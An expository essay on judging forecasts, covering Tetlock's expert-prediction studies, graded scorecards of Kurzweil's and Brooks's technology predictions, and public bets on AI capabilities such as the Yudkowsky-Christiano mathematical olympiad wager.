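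Tetlock's experts were closer to Ana than to Cleo. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said the book's major finding was serious overconfidence.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their political leaning or school of thought. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs work within one tradition and apply its central idea widely, while foxes draw on many traditions and tolerate the contradictions between them.

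Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination than hedgehogs, but they did not beat the simple rules either. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that Tetlock could push more foxes than hedgehogs into giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%. A person who can imagine a good story for every outcome might give 50%, 40% and 30% to three outcomes when only one can happen, for an impossible total of 120%.

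### Five defences

Tetlock also recorded what experts told him when their forecasts failed. In his book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he gives an example from public life. Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq had predicted that American forces would find weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock lists the replies they gave when the weapons did not turn up, and notes the replies' "suspicious similarities" to the defences he found in other controversies.

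Some supporters told critics to be patient because the weapons would still be found. This is the defence that only the timing was wrong, and a missed deadline can't refute it if the claim is that something will happen eventually. Forecasters can limit their use of this defence by giving probabilities for several dates. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − 0.9^*T*. That is 41% over five years, 65% over ten and 93% over twenty-five. "Not yet" is a good answer after five years without the event, but after twenty-five the forecaster is asking people to accept an outcome she had given only a 7% chance. Forecasters could use the same defence for dated predictions about AI, such as those in AI 2027.

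Specialists on the Soviet Union often claimed that what they had predicted almost happened. In 1988, Tetlock had asked them how firmly the Communist Party would hold power in five years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, those who had expected the party to stay in control pointed to the hardliners' attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, which failed within days. They argued that the party might have survived if the plotters had been more resolute.

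A forecaster can also say that the conditions for the forecast were never met. Some supporters of the Iraq War promised enormous long-term benefits from removing Saddam Hussein if America would "just stay the course". Because nobody had said how many years or soldiers that would require, they could reply that America had not stayed the course if the benefits failed to arrive.

Others said that members of Saddam's party had smuggled the weapons into Syria. On this account, the forecast was sound but failed because of an outside intervention. The usual phrase for excluding such shocks in advance is "all else being equal", but *Forecasting tournaments* points out that all else is never equal outside a laboratory. Forecasters can therefore use this defence after every failure.

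The last group admitted they had overestimated Saddam's arsenal but said they had made the right mistake, because underestimating it would have been worse. That reasoning may justify a decision, but it is a poor defence of a forecast, because someone who thinks a danger is 30% likely can say so and still argue for acting against it.

Any of these explanations can be true in a particular case, but using them only after failures is a sign of bias. Luck helps forecasters as well as hurting them, so a fair-minded expert should sometimes admit that a successful forecast nearly failed. Tetlock subtitled a 1998 article on the subject *I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right*.

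### How far the experts moved

For some questions, Tetlock had experts make what he called reputational bets. Before the outcome was known, they stated how confident they were in their own view of the situation, and how likely each outcome would be if that view or a rival view were right. Tetlock could then apply Bayes' rule to their own estimates to calculate how much the outcome should change their confidence.

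Suppose an expert is 75% confident in her view, which is odds of 3 to 1. She says an outcome is 20% likely if she is right and 60% likely if her rival is right. If the outcome occurs, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.60, or one third, so her odds should fall to 1 to 1 and her confidence to 50%.

Collins reports that after a surprising result, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. In the example, a typical fox would drop from 75% to about 60%, and a typical hedgehog to about 70%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after a result that counted against their view by their own earlier estimates. Faulty memory made it easier not to update, as many experts later claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

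The shortfall isn't necessarily irrational. An expert may learn between the forecast and the outcome that a condition she had assumed did not hold, in which case the likelihoods she stated at the start no longer apply. But she is then the one judging whether her own excuse is valid.

### When a defence is legitimate

Philosophers of science knew this problem long before Tetlock. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis by itself, because deriving a prediction from it requires other assumptions. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point in 1951 from physics to our beliefs as a whole. If a theory *T* and an auxiliary assumption *A* together imply a prediction that fails, we can infer that at least one of them is false, but not which one.

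Suppose an expert gives her theory an 80% probability of being true and, independently, gives an auxiliary assumption 60%. If both are true, the predicted event is certain. Otherwise it has a 30% chance. If the event doesn't happen, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the auxiliary assumption from 60% to 23% and that of the theory from 80% to 62%. She can fairly say that the assumption was probably wrong, but she should also be less confident in her theory.

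Now suppose she had been 95% sure of the auxiliary assumption. The same failure would then lower her confidence in the theory from 80% to 17%. An expert can blame the conditions for a failed forecast with only a modest loss of confidence in the theory if she voiced real doubts about them beforehand, but not if she treated them as a formality. This is a good reason to write down the assumptions along with the forecast.

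People rarely write them down, so a test that works after the fact is useful. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed one around 1970. He described a scientific tradition as a core of central claims surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, and he thought scientists were entitled to defend the core by changing the belt. He called a tradition progressive if these changes predicted something the old version did not and observation confirmed at least some of the new predictions, and degenerating if they only explained away each failure after it occurred.

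In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades and never found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both planets were legitimate proposals because each gave astronomers a place to look.

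Of the Iraq defences, the Syria story does better on this test than "be patient". It makes a new prediction, that there should be traces such as convoys, storage sites and witnesses. Finding them would support the story, and failing to find them would count against it. "Be patient" predicts nothing new unless it comes with a date. The productivity J-curve also makes a new prediction, about how firms spend their staff's time.

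Tetlock and colleagues propose that, at the start of a dispute, rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets on the questions that divide them. "Lakatosian scorecards" are meant to give each side a reason to honour the result.

### Criticisms and replies

The economist Bryan Caplan called the book perhaps the best ever written on political psychology, but argued on Econlib (2007) that it underestimated experts. He wrote that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had deliberately left out what he called dumb questions. Experts would presumably do well on those, so a test without them shrinks the gap between experts and everyone else. The criticism is fair, and it limits what the study can show about the value of expertise in general, but it does not excuse overconfidence on the hard questions.

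Another economist, John Cochrane, argued in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011) that economies are inherently hard to forecast and that failed forecasts don't prove the forecasters incompetent. He also defended hedgehogs, on the ground that a simple picture and a few basic principles are the best guide in policy debates. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the 2005 book or a later symposium had already considered each of his defences. Cochrane's first defence explains poor discrimination but not poor calibration, because a person who knows that the world is unforecastable should give probabilities close to the past frequencies, and would then be well calibrated.

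The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) found the results unsurprising. He wrote that experts know unusually many facts about their subject, and that their training doesn't give them a reliable way to turn facts into predictions. This is probably right, but Tetlock had recruited people who gave advice, and policy advice usually includes a forecast of what the policy will do.

Tschoegl and Armstrong accept that hedgehogs forecast worse but argue that they are still useful. Tschoegl had worked in Tokyo as an economist for a Swiss bank, whose clients wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. By his account, their rule of thumb was to talk to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then take the average and the spread. A hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus is no use to such clients, so stubbornness is part of the job.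 On this view, the 19% figure partly reflects this role, and nobody, including the hedgehog, should take a single hedgehog's probability at face value.

Some experts complained about the scoring, so Tetlock tried several adjustments, but according to Collins none of them closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. He and his colleagues later took the "it almost happened" defence literally and went back to forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 25 years. That range was longer than in the main study but much shorter than in some later tournaments, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

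The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if certain near misses had occurred. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the samples were small and the forecasters had been in a hurry, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But an expert who wants credit for near misses has to count all of them, including those that would have made her record worse.

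## Scoring an optimist and a sceptic: Kurzweil and Brooks

Tetlock chose the questions for his experts and had them answer with probabilities. People who predict technology in public usually choose their own questions, give no probabilities, and are the only ones to grade the results, if anyone does. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, have been more open to checking than most. Both published long lists of dated predictions and later reviewed them. Outside graders have also scored Kurzweil's predictions, much more harshly than he did.

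### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil bases his predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He holds that basic measures of information technology, such as computing power per dollar, grow exponentially and keep doing so when one kind of hardware replaces another. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he used this law to predict life in 2009, 2019 and later decades.

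In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He argued that he had made his predictions by decade, so a short delay should not count against him.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a second opinion. He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and looked for volunteers on Reddit and on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people follow AI. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, according to his *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013). They worked through the statements in random order and graded each from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". The nine volunteers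 made 531 judgements in total; one graded all 172 statements and another only 10.

Armstrong told volunteers to interpret words such as "many" or "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. To count as correct, a prediction also had to be one that somebody in 1999 could have used to their advantage. The instructions were more lenient about timing and difficulty, since anything that had come true by 2011 counted and an obvious prediction scored as well as a bold one.

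A separate group graded the same predictions on Youtopia, a website that awarded points for volunteer work. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Of the 46 volunteers, 34 submitted a total of 3,078 judgements, and 24 of those 34 graded every statement. The table compares the results, reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, with the earlier ones. The volunteers' figures are shares of all their judgements.

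| Graders | Target year | Statements | True or weakly true | Undecided or partly right | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42%. The volunteers had already allowed two extra years, and Kurzweil gave himself 78% even without the twelve "essentially correct" predictions. Most of the gap must come from how Kurzweil and the volunteers interpreted the wording, counted the statements and understood the facts. One reader commenting on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) suggested that when several statements depended on one failed assumption, Kurzweil might count a single error where Armstrong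 counted four.

The twenty-year forecasts did worse than the ten-year ones, but the comparison is not quite fair, because Armstrong asked the later volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019. Two more years would have helped Kurzweil for reasons unrelated to his theory. He had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would be remote, and in 2020 the pandemic arguably made both true for a while.

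Some readers thought Kurzweil had foreseen the right events but dated them too early, which is the timing defence from Tetlock's study. If his dates are ten years too early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true by 2039. One reader gave the first version a probability of 15% and the second 25%. A rising score alone would not confirm either, because useful technologies rarely disappear, so almost any list of predicted inventions becomes more accurate over time.

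### How far the graders agreed

For each 2019 statement, Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of the grades, which measures how widely they spread around their average. It would be 0 if everyone gave the same grade, about 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly from 1 to 5, and 2 if half the graders chose "true" and half "false". The average standard deviation was 0.97, so the graders agreed moderately well.

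The graders agreed completely on only five statements and marked all five false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, such as the claim that a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch would be widely available. They disagreed most (standard deviation 1.7) about the claim that computing was now "everywhere", so that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue". Two people could know the same facts about schools and still grade that claim differently, because Kurzweil never gave a figure for "rarely". Before the grading began, a reader commenting on Armstrong's call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), quoted another statement, about how employees' own learning complicates an unnamed "issue", and asked what Kurzweil was talking about.

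Graders who agree with each other can still all be too generous. Experiments with horoscopes have found that people accept a vague statement about themselves and would have accepted its opposite too. To check for this, a reader of Armstrong's work proposed showing some graders the original predictions and others a reversed version, such as "this technology will not be common". If 60% of the first group accept a statement and 60% of the second accept its opposite, the total is 120%, so the graders are accepting too much.

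### Computers in clothing and jewellery

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marked this prediction correct. His evidence included phones in shirt pockets, iPods clipped to sleeves, processors in hearing aids, and a brand of jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He argued that such devices are computers and are personal, whatever shops call them, and that "commonly" does not mean "always".

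A lenient grader could accept most of that, since small computers had become common by 2009 and people carried them everywhere. A strict grader would object that a phone in a pocket is not embedded in clothing, and that hardly anyone in 2009 wore a computer as an earring. Armstrong's test is whether someone could have used the prediction to their advantage. Someone who read the sentence in 1999 and invested in portable devices would have done well, but someone who took it literally and invested in computerised jewellery would probably have lost money. "Weakly false" seems the fairest grade, because the literal claim about clothing and jewellery is the bold part of the sentence, and it failed.

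### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has worked in AI since 1976 and co-founded iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), he wrote that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. On 1 January 2018, he published three tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. Each prediction has a date in one of three forms: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He promised to review the predictions every January until 2050.

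Brooks colours the date of each prediction once he can judge it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) used green for accurate, red for too pessimistic and blue for too optimistic. Light blue marks predictions that were technically correct but missed the spirit of what he expected. For example, he had predicted that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. None did, but he had thought such lanes were the likely way forward and nobody was building them, so he changed the green to light blue. By January 2023 he had fourteen greens and one red.

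The latest edition is from July 2026. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven dates early. Six were "no earlier than" dates that he now considers safe:

- **Cars:** driverless taxis in fifty large US cities (2028), a ban on human drivers in part of a major city (2027), and electric cars at 30% of US car sales (2027).
- **Robots:** physical help for elderly people with several daily tasks (2028), and carrying a parcel from a van to inside the front door (2028).
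- **Space:** regular orbital flights for paying customers (2027).

The seventh was too optimistic. He had expected suborbital tourist flights to run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies that offer them have paused their flights. Nineteen predictions remain open, none with a date before 2030.

In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that his predictions held up "pretty well", though he was a little too optimistic overall. He left the wording of the original predictions unchanged, so anyone can check his grades, but he is the only grader and some of his decisions are debatable. For example, he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing. They did become the centre of the field in 2023. But deep learning means training neural networks with many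 layers, and he describes language models in the same post as deep networks with many more layers, so a strict grader would say that nothing beyond deep learning has emerged.

He also predicted that by 2025 there would be products that could converse without obvious repetition and remember long-term context. He marked this as too optimistic because language models lack a real memory, but a lenient grader could have marked it right, since OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT in 2024 that carries details from one conversation to the next.

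### A taxi without a driver

Brooks was most clearly too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years earlier than he had predicted.

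Brooks did not accept that the prediction had failed. Waymo's cars can get help from remote staff, who tell them, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. Brooks has also found that the cars choose where to pick him up and rarely drop him at his house. He put the service in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that resemble what he had predicted would take much longer but are not what companies had promised.

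He had some basis for this before the event. In January 2019 he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But Waymo's remote staff give occasional instructions and do not steer, so his 2019 definition does not clearly exclude the service. A passenger who books a car and rides across the city with the driver's seat empty has reason to think the predicted event has happened.

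In July 2026 Brooks relaxed the definition for his prediction about fifty cities and counted services with remote helpers. The change did not hurt his score, because Waymo operated in only five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. If he had applied the same definition to the 2032 prediction, he would have had to colour it red.

| Prediction | If the grader is lenient about what counts as the event | If the grader is strict |
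|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: computers common in clothing and jewellery by 2009 | It happened, so he was right | It did not, so he was wrong |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis with arbitrary stops before 2032 | It happened, so he was wrong | It has not, so he is right so far |

A lenient definition of an event favours forecasters who predicted it over those who predicted it would not happen. Kurzweil and Brooks each chose the definition that favoured his own predictions. A grader comparing an optimist with a sceptic has to set one level of strictness first and apply it to both.

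### What a naive forecaster would have scored

Armstrong thought that even a 30% success rate was far better than chance, because the predictions were so specific. But "chance" is hard to define here, since Kurzweil could have predicted any number of things, and most random guesses about 2009 would have been false. A better comparison is with simple rules like those Tetlock used, which assume that nothing changes or that the current trend continues.

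The first rule exposes safe predictions. Graders rated Kurzweil's prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue in 2019 as his most accurate for that year. That wasn't certain in 1999, but anyone who expected no change would have made the same forecast. Kurzweil also predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's method split this into two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got half marks for a sentence whose only bold claim was wrong. Brooks's tables include an even safer prediction, that there would be "academic rumblings" about the limits of deep learning "by 2017". He published the tables after that year had ended.

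The second rule is a fairer comparison for Kurzweil because so many of his predictions are about computers getting better. He predicted that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion calculations a second, by 2009. The speed of the top machine in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers grew by 86% a year, from about 0.06 trillion calculations a second when the ranking began in June 1993 to 1.34 trillion in June 1998.

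- If nothing had changed, the fastest machine in June 2009 would have stayed at 0.0013 petaflops.
- If the trend had continued, it would have reached 0.00134 × 1.86^11, or about 1.2 petaflops.
- The actual leader reached 1.1 petaflops.

Kurzweil's figure was about 18 times too high. That was much closer than a forecast of no progress, which would have been more than 800 times too low, but extending the line on the graph would have been far more accurate than either. He defended the prediction by pointing out that IBM would have a 20-petaflop machine running in 2012, so he was only a few years out. That is a good reply to critics who thought such machines were many decades away, but it doesn't show that he could forecast better than someone who simply extended the trend.

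Another problem with counting correct predictions about computers is that they are not independent. A forecaster who predicts faster laptops, faster supercomputers and faster phones can score three successes from one trend, so the total depends more on how many ways he phrased the idea than on how much he foresaw.

Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions have the opposite weakness, because someone who expects nothing to change will get them all right. Brooks compares himself with twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives and companies had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none came true. He was clearly better informed than the executives, but someone who knew nothing about cars and expected no progress would also have correctly rejected all eighteen forecasts.

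Electric cars show that extending the trend can be a worse rule than assuming nothing changes. In the third quarter of 2022 they made up 6% of US car sales, and their sales had grown 68% in a year. Brooks calculated that this rate would bring the share to about 28% in 2025, and he began to wonder whether his 2018 prediction, that the share would reach 30% no earlier than 2027, had been too pessimistic. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%. His prediction was right, but assuming no change would have led to the same prediction, and it would have missed the 2025 share by less than three percentage points.

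Brooks shows more skill where he set both an earliest and a latest date. In 2018, American companies were officially scheduled to launch people into orbit that year. He predicted that the first launch would come between 2019 and 2021, and SpaceX did it in 2020. Both the schedule and the rule that nothing changes would have been wrong. He also expected a second company to do it by 2022, but Boeing took until June 2024. Two-sided predictions like these are the best evidence in his tables, but there are few of them.

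Readers of Armstrong's assessment also suggested human baselines. Kurzweil could publish new predictions, and a group of non-experts could record at the time which ones they believed. If the group proved as accurate as Kurzweil when the predictions were checked ten years later, his success would be no evidence of special insight. One reader remembered reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as a high-school student around 1999 and marking in the margins which predictions he agreed with. He promised to look for his copy. This kind of comparison would be a little unfair to Kurzweil, since thinking of a prediction is harder than agreeing with one.

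### Missing probabilities and missing questions

Neither man attached probabilities to his predictions, so we can't calculate a Brier score for either. If we leave out the undecided judgements on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and treat the rest as true or false, about 48% are true. If Kurzweil had given every statement a probability of 90%, his Brier score would be 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. If he had said 60%, it would be 0.26. The same predictions could therefore come from a wildly overconfident forecaster or a fairly modest one. His tone suggests high confidence, but not a specific probability that could be scored.

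Famous successes distort the record further. Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Admirers repeat this prediction far more often than his forecast about artificial touch. Kurzweil complains that his critics overemphasize his failures. He wrote that one of them listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored well over a hundred others. Grading the whole list, as Armstrong's volunteers did, avoids both problems.

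A scorecard leaves out predictions that the forecaster never published. Brooks admits that when Bitcoin was above $12,000, he almost predicted when it would fall to $200, but he left the prediction out because he knew nothing about the subject. He also never asked himself how often SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would fly, so his scorecard has no red mark for failing to foresee its growth. The rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, an increase of 38% a year that Brooks calls phenomenal.

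### An older list

The scoring rules mattered just as much for an earlier set of forecasts. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and reported that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, but fewer than half in every other field. A reviewer's overall score for Kahn and Wiener would therefore depend heavily on which fields the reviewer included.

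Many items on the list also combine several claims. The first covers lasers for measuring, communication, cutting, welding, power transmission, lighting and other purposes. Most of those uses were routine by 2000, but sending power by laser was not. The item would therefore fail if a grader required every part to be right, but pass if it was enough for the main idea to come true. The same choice affected Kurzweil's results. One reader who applied the stricter standard gave him a success rate of 10% to 20%, where Armstrong's more forgiving approach had given at least 50%.

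The two approaches suit different purposes. Partial credit works for judging whether a forecaster has a useful general sense of the future. But for someone who has to act on a specific prediction, such as an investor in laser power stations, the part that failed may be the only part that matters.

### Brooks's next ten years

In 2025 Brooks made five new predictions for the decade to the end of 2035. They are a step backwards in one respect, because they include few measures for scoring them. For example, he writes that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands". Even if robot hands improve enormously by 2036, he and the robot makers could still disagree about whether they are "pathetic".

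Brooks has already described skills that could replace it. He complains that robot makers have not shown machines doing things people do easily, such as grasping an unseen object or handling several small objects with one hand. If there were a list of such tasks, with a required success rate and a judge whom the robot makers also accept, both sides could grade the results in 2036.

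## Bets on what AI would be able to do

Brooks and the robot makers have not agreed on a list of tasks that would settle their dispute, but other opponents have drawn up such lists, chosen judges, and staked money or reputation on the outcome. These bets test the technology more directly than the one on productivity, since the business cycle cannot change whether a model solves a maths problem. People can still disagree about whether the model solved it under the right conditions and what the solution proves.

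### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

One of these bets is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could wipe out humanity, and Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people want. Both expect AI to transform the world, but they disagree about how suddenly the change will come.

Christiano expects growth figures to give some warning of transformative AI. World output now doubles about every 25 years. He predicts that it will double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano expects this because a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first and is already useful. Yudkowsky thinks AI may be more like the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse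 version a year earlier. He also doubts that early AI would show up in growth figures, because regulators can keep a new technology off the market for years.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this online in late 2021, they looked for something to bet on and found very little. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but Christiano didn't expect that either. Christiano was willing to bet on growth, and gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the end of the world was too close to leave time for four years of growth.

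Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems over two days, worth seven points each. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 under the students' time limits. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure and, when he didn't, treated his forecast as exactly 16%. Christiano named credibility as the stake and measured it in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds.

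| Outcome | Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Likelihood ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 for Yudkowsky | 1 bit |
| No AI wins gold | 84% | 92% | 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.10 for Christiano | about 1/8 bit |

Someone who began with equal trust in the two men's views should therefore have put 67% on Yudkowsky's after a gold, or 52% on Christiano's without one. Christiano first recommended roughly this update, but withdrew the recommendation when a reader objected that neither man had studied the question for long. The reader would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by about 5% after a gold instead of doubling it. The smaller increase seems closer to right, because the ratio of 2 comes from two quick estimates, and someone with a good theory can still make a poor estimate.

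In July 2025 two companies announced gold-medal scores at the olympiad. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit and earned 35 of 42 points from the olympiad's own graders, exactly the threshold for gold. OpenAI's model solved the same five. Three former medallists marked its proofs, according to Scientific American, which added that only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better. Christiano accepted the result, and Yudkowsky won the bet.

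He won the bet, but he had still thought gold unlikely. His Brier score for the event is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85 (lower is better), both much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

### Three conditions that could have changed the winner

The bettors had borrowed their definition of success from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest for AI developers. Its rules required developers to publish their system's code before the olympiad began. Yudkowsky called that requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his forecast was about the technical capability. If the bettors had kept the rule, Christiano would have won, because neither Google nor OpenAI had made its model public.

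The deadline was unclear too. Yudkowsky had referred to a capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant a system built before that year's olympiad in July. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that he would have put the probability at about 10% if companies had until December to attempt the 2025 problems. The models succeeded in July, so the ambiguity did not affect the outcome.

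The comment also allowed one system to write many candidate proofs and choose one to submit, but did not allow a company to run a hundred separate attempts and report the one that won gold. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), wrote that a team of students who might not reliably win bronze could reach gold if their leader gave them several days per problem, offered hints, or submitted only the best of their six answers. He declined to comment on any result whose developers had not disclosed their method in advance. Google's result is easier to trust in one respect, because the olympiad's graders marked the proofs, but they did not check the process that produced them.

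### The hardest problem

Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads, because he thought machines would struggle most with problems that need an unusual idea. To avoid arguments later, he set a rule for choosing the problem. It would normally be problem 6, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra.

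| Year | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Problem the rule selects | Did an AI solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combinatorics, unsolved | Algebra, solved | 3 | No |
| 2025 | Number theory, solved | Combinatorics, unsolved | 6 | No |

Without the second exception, 2024 would have been awkward for Christiano. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its systems had solved the problem that students found hardest, which only five contestants got right. He could still have pointed out that some of the solutions took up to three days, but the exception meant he didn't need that defence. The exception also matched his prediction, since the systems failed on both combinatorics problems.

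Christiano would therefore have won a bet on the hardest problem, on the same results that won Yudkowsky the bet on gold. But that win would have been only slight evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, but if he had said 8%, the likelihood ratio in Christiano's favour would have been 0.96 / 0.92, or 1.04.

Luck also played a large part in the medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, a level only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Only one other olympiad in that period had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest. The same models might have won silver at an ordinary olympiad,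 which has two hard problems. In 2024, on the other hand, Google's systems had missed gold by one point, scoring 28.

### Whether gold said anything about sudden progress

Christiano had written that an AI gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden transition from 30% to 50%. He would raise both by less if AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, which is what happened.

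These numbers also commit him to a change in the other case. His 25% has to be the average of what he would believe after each outcome, weighted by how likely he thought each was. With *x* as his probability after no gold:

0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × *x*, so *x* = 0.237

Four years without a gold, which he expected anyway, should have lowered his estimate by little more than one percentage point.

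He had warned that the result would be almost useless for settling the original dispute. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, offered no trend to extrapolate and mattered little to the economy, so his view that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable fields gave him no clear prediction about it. This warning is hard to reconcile with a jump from 30% to 50% in his probability of a sudden transition, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3. He explained the jump by saying that a gold medal would show that engineering effort matters more than the slow growth of general models. But OpenAI said its model was a general one with very little olympiad-specific work, so his explanation fits less well.

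Both men could reconcile what happened with their views. Google's score rose by one problem in a year, which looks gradual. But in the first year Google used specialised systems that took days and needed experts to translate the problems, and a year later it used a language model that worked from the same questions as the students and finished on time. That looks more like a jump. After the result, one reader commented that he had lost track of which models of the world had led the two men to disagree.

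### Five pictures

Alexander made his own bet in June 2022, after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. It could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked for a fox wearing the lipstick, it might draw the astronaut wearing it instead. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A reader called Vitor thought the failure showed that DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world, and that fixing it was about as hard as building human-level AI.

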